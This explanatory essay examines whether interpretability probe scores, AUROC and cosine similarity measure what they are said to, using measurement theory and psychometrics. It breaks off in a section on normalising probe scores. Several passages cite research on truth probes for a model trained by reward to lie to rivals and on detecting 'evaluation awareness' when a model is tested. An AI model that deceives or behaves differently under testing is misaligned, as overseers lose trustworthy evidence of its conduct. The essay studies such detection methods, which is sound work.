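# Do probe outputs and similarity scores measure what they are said to measure in neural networks?

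## What are these scores, and what are they said to measure?

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn, look in those numbers for human concepts, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a prompt comes from a test. They compute a score, usually with simple arithmetic, and name it after the concept. People then treat the score as a measurement of that concept.

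A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given input, it computes a vector of numbers at each layer and token position, called a *hidden state* and written h below. In real models this vector has thousands of entries. A sentence therefore has many hidden states, and a score for the sentence can depend on which layer and position somebody picks, or on whether they average over positions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tracked a sentiment score at negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", through the small language model GPT2-small. Between the first layer and the tenth, the score flipped in 78% to 100% of their 27 examples, depending on which of five methods produced it.

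### From hidden states to scores

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regressor that researchers train on a network's hidden states to predict an attribute that somebody has labelled. The network itself stays frozen. For a yes-or-no attribute the probe comes down to

s(h) = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and the dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The *probe output* is s(h), before anyone applies a threshold. Logistic regression, a common way of fitting w and b, squashes s(h) into a probability between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels.

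*Probe accuracy* is how well a probe predicts labels it did not see in training. At its simplest, it is the share of held-out inputs whose scores fall on the correct side of a threshold. Many papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not require a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 when every positive example scores higher than every negative one.

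One can also do without a classifier. Take the mean hidden state of the positive examples, μ₊, subtract the mean of the negative ones, μ₋, and the result d = μ₊ − μ₋ is a *concept direction*, a vector that researchers take to stand for the concept. (The weights w of a probe can serve as one too.) The *direction score* of an input is d·h. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths,

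cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

so it runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them.

Suppose a network gave four short film reviews the two-dimensional hidden states in the table, and a probe trained on other reviews had w = (1, 1) and b = −1. The numbers are invented. The last review is sarcastic.

| Review | Label | h | Probe output | Direction score | Cosine of h with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
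| "A joy from start to finish." | positive | (3, 1) | 3 | 7 | 0.99 |
| "Quietly moving." | positive | (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0.80 |
| "Dull and far too long." | negative | (−2, 0) | −3 | −4 | −0.89 |
| "Just what we needed, another sequel." | negative | (2, 1) | 2 | 5 | 1.00 |

The first probe output is 1×3 + 1×1 − 1 = 3. With the threshold at zero, the probe classifies three reviews correctly and the sarcastic one as positive, so its accuracy is 0.75. The AUROC compares each positive review with each negative one. The positive review has the higher output in three of the four pairs and ties in the other, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. If b were −3.5, the probe would misclassify "Quietly moving" instead of the sarcastic review, but the AUROC would not change because it depends only on the order of the outputs.

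The positive reviews have mean (2, 1.5) and the negative ones have mean (0, 0.5), so the difference of means is d = (2, 1). To keep the example small, d here comes from the same four reviews that it scores. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes the common practice as computing d on a separate set of contrasting examples and then applying it unchanged.

The reviews rank differently in each column. By direction score, the sarcastic review comes second, ahead of "Quietly moving", and the AUROC drops to 0.75. By cosine, it comes first because its hidden state points exactly along d, and the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. Cosine ignores the length of h, which helped distinguish joy from sarcasm in this example. The rankings differ even though w and d are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 3/√10, or about 0.95, between them.

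In real networks too, directions with a cosine close to 1 can differ in how well they classify text. Tigges and colleagues built sentiment directions from templated film reviews, and in GPT2-small's first layer the difference of means and the weights of a logistic probe had a cosine of 0.991. They took such high cosines as a sign that the methods all approximate one direction. But they also used the extreme scores along each direction to sort tokens from ordinary web text into positive and negative. Judged against labels from the language model GPT-4, the difference of means was right 80% of the time and the logistic probe 89%.

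### What each number is a score of

A probe output or direction score describes one input as a particular network processes it at one layer and position. Probe accuracy and AUROC are calculated over a set of labelled reviews, so a single review such as "Quietly moving" has neither. Researchers usually use these measures to judge the network and layer that supplied the hidden states. A cosine describes a pair of vectors. When both are concept directions, people take it to describe two concepts or two methods. When one is a hidden state, as in the last column of the table, the cosine is used as a score of the input.

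Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, hold that claims about linear representations are well defined only relative to a model, a place in the model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Their best example is a small network that other researchers had trained on records of games of Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached 62% to 75% accuracy. Probes on the same network for whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99% at the fourth layer. A reader who knew only the first result might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

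The choice of label can matter as much, even when the inputs stay fixed. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) tested a linear read-out of a small auditing model on 720 replies by language models, half of them written under prompts meant to bring out a trait such as sycophancy. The AUROC was 0.804 when the label was whether the reply was written under such a prompt, and 0.690 when it was whether the reply showed the trait. Another language model assigned the second label, so the 0.690 measures agreement with that model's judgment, not with established fact. Still, the two AUROCs measure different things, so a paper that reports only one "AUROC for sycophancy" needs to specify the label.

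### How the scores came into use

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the probe its name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They used probes to score layers. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Similar work on language had begun the year before, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say it flourished from 2016 to 2019 and produced a catalogue of what one can extract from a network's activations. Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the method, which was prominent by then, and its known weaknesses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, studied the classifier's weights themselves. They trained a classifier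 to separate a network's activations on pictures of a concept from its activations on random pictures, and called the vector perpendicular to the boundary a concept activation vector. They then sorted new pictures by their cosine similarity to this vector (the striped images nearest to a "CEO" vector were pinstripes). From 2023 on, researchers extended the idea to language models and to more ambitious concepts, such as honesty and harmfulness. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, describe one method, which runs the model on contrasting inputs, subtracts the hidden states of each pair, and takes the main axis of the differences as the concept's direction. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. One version of the hypothesis in their survey is that a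 linear probe can measure the concept.

### Three readings of one probe output

Go back to the sarcastic review and its probe output of 2. Is that number a mistake?

If the output measures whether the reviewer liked the film, which is a property of the text, then it is wrong. If it measures what the network encodes about the text, it is less clear whether the output is wrong. The hidden state may not separate sarcasm from praise, or it may do so along a direction that this probe has missed. If it measures what the network treats as true, the output may be exactly right, because the network may have treated the sarcasm as sincere praise. The formula w·h + b does not favour any of these interpretations, and each would need different evidence.

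Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explicitly uses probes to study the text. The probe turns a hidden state into a single number that stands for a concept in the input, and Klein tests what this score tracks in the text, not how the model goes on to use the hidden state. In this use, the network is part of the measuring instrument, so the evidence has to come from texts. The score should match the texts' labels, and it should stay the same when an editor changes another attribute of the text and leaves the target concept alone. For example, a score for occupation should not change when an editor changes the gendered words in a biography.

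Whether a probe shows what a network encodes depends on what "encodes" means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proposes to define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, that is, how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the attribute. The same paper points out that, under a mild assumption, a network's vectors for the words of a sentence contain exactly as much information about the attribute as the sentence itself does. Finding that information in the network would then tell us nothing new about the network. Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to say when a language model represents a property of its input. *Representation in large language models* (2025) requires, among other things,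 that the state carry the information and that the network be able to exploit it. That paper treats a successful probe as a simple test of both. This seems too generous about exploitation, since a separately trained classifier may extract information that the network's own later layers cannot. Evidence for exploitation would have to involve the network's behaviour in some way.

The most demanding claim is that a score measures what a network believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare a belief probe to a brain scan used to tell whether a person thinks a claim is true. They propose that an internal representation is belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent across related claims, uniform across subject matters, and used when the network produces its output. High probe accuracy is evidence for the first of these. A more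 immediate difficulty is choosing the labels, because a belief probe should agree with the network even where the network is wrong. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) offers a workable definition of a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently, over five sampled answers, when it has no incentive to lie. The study then discards every question on which that answer is false, which is sensible for testing whether probes recover knowledge the model demonstrably has. But on the remaining questions, default belief and truth have the same labels, so a probe that succeeds there could be tracking either. It could also be tracking something else. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth probes may track how coherent or how likely a statement sounds.

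In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) describes an experiment in which the same probe score can be interpreted in two ways. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a truth probe only on ally prompts, where the true bit is always the prescribed answer, so the same probe could equally be called a prescribed-answer probe. On rival prompts the two labels are opposites. For a model that had learned from rewards to lie to every rival, the probe's final-layer AUROC on rival prompts, averaged over three training runs, was 0.006 for truth and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The truth was still recoverable from the hidden states, although the first figure alone could easily suggest that the network had hidden or dropped it. A probe trained on ally and rival prompts together ranked the same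 rival hidden states perfectly by the true bit. This second probe had more training data, and more varied data, and it may be reading a retained copy of the prompt, which states the bit outright. Jayabahu leaves open whether the model in any sense believed the true bit.

A score is often named for something the data have not established. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) calls a direction score "unverbalized evaluation awareness", meaning that the model registers that it is being tested but does not mention it. The score is the mean dot product of the hidden states with a unit-length direction. On 120 held-out items, its AUROC was 0.81 at the best layer, compared with an average of 0.48 for random directions. The labels recorded whether each text came from testing or deployment, so the AUROC is decent evidence that the score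 distinguishes test prompts from deployment prompts. On its own, it does not show whether the network takes itself to be in a test.

In measurement theory, numbers represent an attribute when relations among the numbers match relations among the things measured. Any conclusion drawn from the numbers must also hold for every other assignment of numbers that represents those relations equally well. Do probe outputs, accuracies and cosines meet these conditions for the attributes they are said to measure? If they sometimes don't, which claims about what networks have learned fail as a result?

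## What does measurement theory require of a score?

The standard example of measurement is length. If two straight rods lie side by side with one pair of ends level, you can see which is longer without using numbers. You can also join two rods end to end and compare the result with a third. A good assignment of numbers to the rods lets you work out the results of these comparisons from the numbers alone. The *representational theory of measurement* extends this idea to other attributes. It grew out of nineteenth-century work on physical quantities, and psychologists, mathematicians and philosophers developed it from the 1950s on, partly because several physicists had denied that psychologists could measure anything. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set it out at length in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement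 in Science*, it remains the most influential mathematical theory of measurement.

### From rods to numbers

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, start with a set of objects and some relations among them, which together make up an *empirical structure*. For rods, write a ≿ b when rod a is at least as long as rod b, and a ∘ b for the rod you get by joining a to b. The other ingredient is a *numerical structure*, here the positive numbers with ≥ and +. A *homomorphism* is a rule f that gives every rod a number so that

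f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a ≿ b

f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

A measure of length assigns numbers to rods so that a ≿ b (rod a is at least as long as rod b) exactly when a's number is at least as large as b's. Rods of the same length therefore get the same number. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, calls this a strong homomorphism because the condition has to hold in both directions. An ordinary homomorphism only has to carry relations from the objects over to the numbers, so giving every rod the number 5 would count as preserving their order, since 5 ≥ 5 is true whenever a ≿ b.

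The probe outputs for the four film reviews in the previous section were 3 for "A joy from start to finish", 2 for "Quietly moving", −3 for "Dull and far too long" and 2 for the sarcastic review of the sequel. Suppose careful readers rank the reviews from most to least favourable as joy, moving, sequel, dull. The outputs put five of the six pairs in the same order as the readers do. "Quietly moving" and the sequel review have the same output, although the readers find "Quietly moving" more favourable, so the probe output is not a homomorphism for this ranking. It would be a homomorphism if the readers had judged those two reviews equally favourable.

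Reviews have no counterpart to joining rods. Norman Campbell, a physicist who turned to the philosophy of measurement, thought that the lack of such an operation ruled out measurement in psychology. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied that any consistent rule for assigning numbers would do. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, take a position between the two. They agree with Campbell that numbers need a basis in observed relations, but they hold that relations other than joining can provide it. (In conjoint measurement, for example, one observes how two attributes together affect the order of a third.)

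### When do suitable numbers exist?

A *representation theorem* is a proof that a homomorphism exists whenever the empirical relations satisfy certain axioms. For order alone, the relation must be connected, so that any two objects are comparable, and transitive, so that a ≿ b and b ≿ c together imply a ≿ c. Suppes proves in *Representation Theory and the Analysis of Structure* that these two axioms suffice for a finite set. His proof constructs the homomorphism by grouping tied objects into classes, ordering the classes, and assigning each object the position of its class.

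When the axioms fail, no set of scores can represent the judgments. For example, readers might find review A more favourable than B, B more favourable than C, and C more favourable than A. A probe would still assign each review a number, but those numbers could not match all three judgments, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

Rods need more axioms because the number for two joined rods must also equal the sum of their separate numbers. Hölder published an influential set in 1901, as Narens and Luce (1986) recount. In Luce and Suppes's version, the order in which you join rods makes no difference to length. If a is longer than b, it stays longer when you join the same rod to each. Joining a rod to a copy of itself gives something longer. Enough copies of any rod will reach the length of any other. Finally, if a is longer than b, some rod is short enough that joining it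 to b still gives something shorter than a. When all of these axioms hold, you can build f by choosing a unit rod and counting how many copies, laid end to end, match a given rod, with shorter units giving a more precise answer.

### Which other numbers would do as well?

A *uniqueness theorem* is a proof about how much freedom is left in the choice of numbers. For rods it is only the choice of unit. To see why, suppose f and g are both homomorphisms, and compare a rod b with a unit rod u. Join k copies of b and find the number m of unit rods such that m of them are no longer than the k copies of b, while m + 1 are longer. Since f preserves order and joining,

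m·f(u) ≤ k·f(b) < (m + 1)·f(u)

so f(b)/f(u) lies between m/k and (m + 1)/k. The same argument puts g(b)/g(u) between the same two fractions. The two ratios therefore differ by less than 1/k. As this holds however large k is, they are equal, and g is just f multiplied by a constant.

This freedom depends on the numerical relations we have agreed to use. Suppes points out that multiplication can represent joining as correctly as addition can. If we replace f by 2 to the power f, rods of one, two and three metres get the numbers 2, 4 and 8, and joining the first two corresponds to 2 × 4 = 8. Nothing about rods favours the usual system over this one, though the usual one is more convenient.

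A measurement's *admissible transformations* are the changes to its numbers that leave it equally good, and they determine its *scale type*. In 1946, Stevens proposed the four types shown in the table.

| Scale type | What the numbers preserve | Admissible transformations | Example | A kind of statement that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | sameness and difference | any one-to-one replacement | numbers on football shirts | a and b are in the same class |
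| Ordinal | order | any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals | a has more than b |
| Interval | order of differences | x → αx + β, with α > 0 | temperature in °C or °F | the gap from a to b is twice the gap from c to d |
| Ratio | order and joining | x → αx, with α > 0 | length, mass | a has twice as much as b |

Each row follows from asking which changes to the numbers would preserve the relations in its second column. If only sameness counts, any relabelling works as long as different classes keep different numbers. If only order counts, two valid assignments f and g must agree on every comparison, so g always increases when f does. For differences, adding β to every number has no effect, because it cancels in each subtraction, and multiplying by α scales all differences equally. The proof that no other transformation works is longer and requires enough objects. Suppes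 and Zinnes give an example with only three objects, numbered 1, 1.5 and 3. If we know only how the differences compare in size, and we keep the first two numbers, the third could be any number above 2. With only a few objects, the spacing of a scale can therefore be much less determined than the label "interval" suggests.

The scale type of a probe output depends on the attribute being measured and the relations known to hold among its values, not on the formula w·h + b. Suppes and Zinnes make the same point about a spring balance. If the procedure behind its dial could establish only the order of masses, its readings would be ordinal even if the dial had equally spaced divisions between two calibrated weights. For a logistic probe, s(h) equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the probe gives to the positive label. Someone who reads the output as the log-odds of that label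 cannot even double it, since that would change every probability except one half. If they read it instead as how favourable the review is, they can double it, and if they know only the order of the reviews, they can apply any increasing function to it.

### Which statements survive?

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement *meaningful* if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation. Suppose yesterday's highest temperature was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F. Today's number is 1.10 times yesterday's, but in Celsius the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. The statement that the ratio is 1.10 is therefore meaningless in this technical sense, since Fahrenheit and Celsius are equally good scales and it holds on only one of them. Adding "in Fahrenheit" makes the statement clear, but then it is partly about Fahrenheit's arbitrary zero.

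Ratios of temperature differences are the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three days with highs of 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise is 19 °F and the second is 20 °F, and their ratio is 0.95 on both scales. They also show that saying one group has a higher mean than another is meaningful on an interval scale.

Such a comparison of means is not safe on an ordinal scale, which matters for anyone who averages probe outputs. Suppose one pair of reviews has outputs of 6 and −1 and another pair has 2 and 2. The first pair has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2. If we pass all four numbers through the logistic function, which is strictly increasing, the means become about 0.63 and 0.88, so the second pair's mean is now higher. If the outputs give only the order of the reviews, we cannot use either result to decide which pair is more favourable on average. The AUROC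 of a set of labelled reviews would not change under this transformation, because it depends only on order.

Dividing by another quantity can go wrong in the same way. Suppes imagines a psychologist with a new test that only ranks children by ability. The psychologist divides each child's score by their age and assumes that a higher quotient means a higher IQ. A seven-year-old who scores 3 gets 3/7, and a twelve-year-old who scores 7 gets 7/12, which is higher. But because the test only ranks the children, the seven-year-old's score could equally well have been 6, which is still below 7, and 6/7 is higher than 7/12.

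### Objections to the theory

A homomorphism is exact, but real measurements contain errors. Even a careful observer can make judgments that fit no exact ordering. For example, a listener may be unable to tell tone a from tone b, or b from c, and still hear a as louder than c. If tones that sound alike must have equal numbers, no assignment works, because a and c would then be equal too. Suppes and Zinnes handle this case with *semiorders*, in which one tone is definitely louder than another only when their numbers differ by more than a fixed threshold. Semiorders do not cover haphazard mistakes. Rizza, who defends measurement theory against recent critics, grants that calibration and error lie outside its mathematics and that the theory is not a complete account of measurement. This reply seems fair, but it means that people who test probes have to supply their own statistics and ask how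 often a score preserves a relation and where it fails. A few reversals scattered among thousands of reviews may not matter much, but the same number, all among sarcastic reviews, may show what the probe actually measures.

A homomorphism is also easy to find if one may choose the relations after the fact. If we define "more favourable" as "has the higher output on this probe", the probe preserves the order of favourableness perfectly. Suppes and Zinnes acknowledge a general version of the problem. For any finite set of objects, whatever the relations among them, some numerical structure has exactly the same pattern, so finding one matters little. They ask for simple and familiar numerical relations, but admit that they cannot say precisely which ones qualify. For probes, the empirical relations need a similar restriction, in that somebody has to establish the order of the reviews without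 looking at the probe. Readers can do this for favourableness, but it is much less clear who or what could supply an independent order for what a network believes.

Suppes and Zinnes call instruments whose readings match no established measurement *pseudopointer* instruments, and mention mental tests and questionnaires as examples. One can always defend the readings as counts, such as the number of correct answers, but then one has to explain what the counts are useful for. Usually they are useful for prediction, as a test score may predict success in college. Many probes are in the same position. High accuracy on held-out data justifies using a probe to predict the labels, but does not by itself justify the claim that its output measures honesty or belief.

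According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Joel Michell argues that whether an attribute has quantitative structure is an empirical question, and that researchers who build mental tests have made no serious attempt to answer it. Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied that some statistical models of test answers can fail to fit, so fitting them indirectly tests the hypothesis that the attribute is quantitative. They dispute how much testing has been done but accept that the hypothesis needs a test. This step is easy to skip with probes, because w·h + b produces a continuous number for any attribute. In the Jayabahu experiment described earlier, the attribute was a secret bit that was either 0 or 1. An output halfway between two others might reflect the probe's uncertainty or some other feature of the prompt, but it does not correspond to half a bit.

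Other philosophers object to the theory's starting point. Realists hold that lengths and the relations between them exist whether or not anybody compares rods. Brent Mundy and Chris Swoyer keep the axioms but take them to be about the lengths themselves instead of the rods. This makes it easier to define error as the gap between the reading and the true value. Defenders of *model-based* accounts distinguish an instrument's *indication*, such as the mark on a ruler, from the *outcome*, which is a claim about the object. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires a model of the measuring process, for example of how the ruler expands when it is warm. The same indication can therefore lead to different outcomes under different models.

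The model-based distinction between indications and outcomes fits probes well. The sarcastic review's output of 2 is an indication, and the three readings of it in the previous section are possible outcomes. Each outcome needs its own model of how the text, the network and the probe are connected, so checking the arithmetic of a score is never enough. The homomorphism still matters, because any outcome that involves order or spacing has to get the order or spacing right.

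### Attributes that nobody can observe directly

We can compare the lengths of rods by eye, but we have no comparable way to order people by intelligence or anxiety. Luce and Suppes say that ability testing is neither a branch nor a precursor of representational measurement. *Psychometrics*, the field that builds and evaluates such tests, relies on statistical models instead. In the Rasch model, one of the simplest, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly are the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If the model fits the answers, it gives each person an estimated ability. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a good fit does not determine what the questions measure. A reading test full of passages about cricket might fit the model well and partly measure knowledge of cricket.

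Psychologists call the missing evidence *construct validity*, where a construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, as some theory describes it. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). For tests that have no accepted standard to check them against, they proposed spelling out how the attribute should relate to other attributes and to behaviour, then checking whether the scores relate in the same way. For example, a theory of sentiment would predict that a score rises when an editor changes "dull" to "moving" and stays the same when the editor changes a western to a comedy. Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so the same score can be valid for one use and not for another. He also warned that a test may cover too little of the construct, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated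 to the construct.

Denny Borsboom thinks this makes validity depend too much on how well theories and correlations fit together. His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, requires that the attribute exists and that variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. On this view, a score that merely correlates with the attribute is not valid. If favourable reviews tend to be longer, a probe that detects only length may classify reviews well without measuring sentiment. Borsboom's demand for a cause seems right, but taken literally, his definition is too permissive. A score that responds to sentiment and also, quite strongly, to length would meet both requirements, so Messick's second warning is needed as well.

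Construct validation also requires a theory of the construct. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova complains that happiness researchers often avoid theorising about happiness and rely instead on what their respondents ordinarily believe, which turns validation into a narrow technical exercise. The same could easily happen with a probe for "evaluation awareness". Without an account of what a network should do differently when it registers that it is being tested, it is hard to tell which further findings would support or undermine the label.

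*Reliability* is about whether the number would come out the same if somebody made the incidental choices again. In the classical model, a score X is the sum of a stable part T, the average over many repetitions, and an error E that changes from one repetition to the next. Reliability is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from the stable part:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

If T has a variance of 4 and E has a variance of 1, the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. If the errors are independent, this is also the expected correlation between two repetitions, and the score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed √0.8, about 0.89. An unreliable score therefore cannot measure anything very well, but a reliable one may still measure the wrong thing, as the probe that picks up length would.

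Running a trained probe twice with the same text, network and weights gives the same output, apart from rounding, which would make every probe look perfectly reliable. Repeated measurements therefore need to vary the sample of training examples, their wording, or the random seed. Generalizability theory, a later development in psychometrics, divides the error among sources like these.

### Five conditions for a score

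Together, the two traditions supply four conditions for a score to support a claim about an attribute. A fifth applies only to some claims.

1. *Preserved relations.* The score must preserve the relations of the attribute on which the claim depends, and a score that does so is *faithful* for that claim. To say that one review is more favourable than another, order is enough. To say that it is twice as favourable, one also needs a zero that is not arbitrary.
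2. *Invariance.* The claim must remain true under every admissible transformation of the numbers. If it changes when somebody picks another equally good scale, it is partly about the choice of scale.
3. *Selectivity.* The score must respond to the target attribute and not to *nuisance attributes*, such as length or topic, that may go along with it in the data. This is the part of construct validity that accuracy on a single dataset can most easily hide.
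4. *Reliability.* The score must come out much the same when someone repeats the incidental choices of the procedure.
5. *Use.* Where the claim is about the network's own representation, the network must use the information that the score reads out.

The fifth condition comes from philosophical theories of representation, such as the accounts by Harding and by Herrmann and Levinstein described earlier. Measurement theory does not require it. A thermometer can measure a room's temperature even if nothing in the room responds to the temperature. Likewise, a probe can measure a review's sentiment from hidden states even if the network never uses the sentiment information in them. Evidence of use is needed only for conclusions about what the network represents or believes.

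## What does a probe's accuracy say about the network?

If a probe predicts part of speech with 97% accuracy on one network and 90% on another, we can conclude that the first network encodes part of speech better only if accuracy measures how well a network encodes an attribute. To check this, we would have to find out without probes which network encodes the attribute better, and then see whether the accuracies fall in the same order. Nobody can do this for real networks, but in two cases the answer seems clear in advance. A network cannot encode labels that somebody invents at random after its training, and an untrained network has learned nothing about language.

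### Random labels and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried the first case. In their part-of-speech task, each word in a sentence has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the *control task*, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising words and memorising their tags. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two results:

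selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the perceptron was much better at memorising the random ones. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy fell only to 97.2% on the real tags but to 80.6% on the random ones. In a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a perceptron did slightly better on the control labels than on the real ones.

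High selectivity does not prove that the network encodes the attribute, although Barez and colleagues take it to. The control only deals with memorised words, and a selective probe may still respond to some other attribute that is correlated with the target. Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its result on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The random tag depends only on the word, and hidden states usually contain the word, so a network that makes words easy to recognise will lower a probe's selectivity even if it also represents part of speech perfectly.

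A control should rule out the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning recover the answer when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label probes by an average AUROC of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good evidence that they use information besides position.

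The second case, the untrained network, is a bigger problem for using accuracy to show what a network has learned. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word, with one whose weights were still random. When the probes were trained on about 50,000 tagged sentences, the untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on part of speech. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical tags, it came within 8 points. With 1% of the probe's training data, it scored below every trained network, and even below always giving each word its most frequent tag.

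Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network still mixes each word with its neighbours, so a probe with enough examples can memorise combinations of words. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word, and the untrained network did better than all of the trained ones. So the untrained network scores well because its hidden states contain the words, which leaves open whether it encodes part of speech.

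### Information that is there and information that is easy to use

In one sense it does. Write T for the label, X for the sentence, H for the network's vectors and I(T; H) for the mutual information between vectors and label. The argument mentioned earlier, that the vectors are exactly as informative as the sentence, rests on the *data-processing inequality*, the theorem that one cannot add information about T by computing something from X:

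I(T; H) ≤ I(T; X)

The two sides are equal if no two sentences share the same vectors, whether or not anybody has trained the network, so mutual information cannot rank such networks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also rejects the worry behind control tasks. If the goal is to estimate information, there is no difference between reading the label from H and learning the task, so researchers should use the best probe they can find. The reason is visible in a decomposition of the same quantity:

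I(T; H) = entropy of T − loss of the probe + gap

The loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The entropy minus the loss is a lower bound on the information. The gap between the bound and the information measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones given H, so it is never negative, and a better probe makes it smaller. The exact value is intractable, as *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out.

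This position is consistent, but I(T; H) is probably not what people mean by encoding. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original for a reader with unlimited computing power, but it is harder for anyone else to read. If encoding means that the attribute is *easy to read*, the definition has to include a limit on the reader. There are two well-developed ways to add one.

The first is *description length*. Imagine sending the labels to somebody who already has the hidden states. You train a probe on the labels sent so far, use it to predict the next one, and pay −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, in bits. The total cost is

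L = −Σ log₂ p(yₜ | hₜ, θₜ₋₁)

where θₜ₋₁ stands for the probe's weights after t − 1 labels. Suppose that on one network the probe gives the first four correct labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and on another 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.95. Both probes end up equally confident, but the first network costs 1.55 bits and the second 3.07, because its probe took longer to learn. (The numbers are invented.) *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) also describes a variational version, which adds the probe's loss to a penalty for how far its weights move from a prior distribution.

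Description length reflects Zhang and Bowman's finding, since a probe that needs more examples to reach the same accuracy produces a longer code. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which introduced the method, reports that its results are more informative and more stable than accuracy. *EigenNoise* (2022) adopted the method partly because random baselines can match trained networks on accuracy. Description length still involves some arbitrary choices, because the code gets longer with more labels and depends on the kind of probe.

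The second way is *usable information*, also called V-information, where V is the set of probes one allows. Let H_V(T | X) be the lowest average loss that any probe in V can achieve from X, and H_V(T) the lowest loss without any input. Then

I_V(X → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | X)

A network can increase usable information, because its computation may put an attribute into a form that a probe in V can read. A later proposal by Hewitt and others, *conditional probing*, asks how much a representation H adds to a baseline B:

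I_V(H → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, H)

Researchers train one probe on B and another on B and H together, then compare the losses. If B is the network's first layer of word vectors, the difference measures what the later layers have added to them.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

What one would still like to know is how much of the possible gain a network has achieved. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place every probe score between two reference points. The method uses R², the share of a quantity's variance that predictions account for, which is 0 for always guessing the mean and 1 for perfect predictions. Let I be the full input to the network (not to be confused with mutual information) and O some restricted part or simple description of it. Then

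floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T | O) is the variance of T that remains once we know O, and E averages it over the data. The floor is therefore the best R² anyone could get from O alone, and the ceiling is the best from the whole input. The difference between them is the *headroom*. For a probe on the hidden states with score R², the normalised score is

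U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

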